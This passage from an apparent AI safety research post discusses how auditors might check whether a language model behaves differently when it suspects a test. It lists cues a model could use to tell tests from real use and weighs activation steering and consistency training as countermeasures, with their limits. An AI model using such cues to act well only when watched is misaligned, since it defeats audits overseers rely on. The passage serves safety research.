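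More realistic prompts would help, but auditors don't know every clue a model might use to distinguish a test from real use. These clues might include an invented company, a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a file that is too tidy. If auditors replace the whole prompt with one from real use, many other things change too, and any difference in behavior could be due to those changes. Auditors also need to record a model's behavior to study it, so they can't test how it behaves when unrecorded.

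Editing internal states avoids some of these problems. Researchers could look for a direction that separates tests from real use, as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and shift the model's states toward real use. But the direction might also represent something else that is common in tests, such as fiction or danger. If the model then behaved worse, the edit might have changed whether the model represents the situation as a test, or it might have damaged the model. Comparing the result with edits of the same size in random directions would help distinguish these two explanations. If behavior didn't change, the model might still represent the situation as a test in a nonlinear form.

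Developers could also use consistency training. They would record how the model behaves when it expects an audit, then train it to behave the same way on prompts without signs of one. This could make the model respond less to the signs of an audit that the developers thought of. But because every training prompt comes from the developers, the model might learn to recognize these prompts and behave differently elsewhere.
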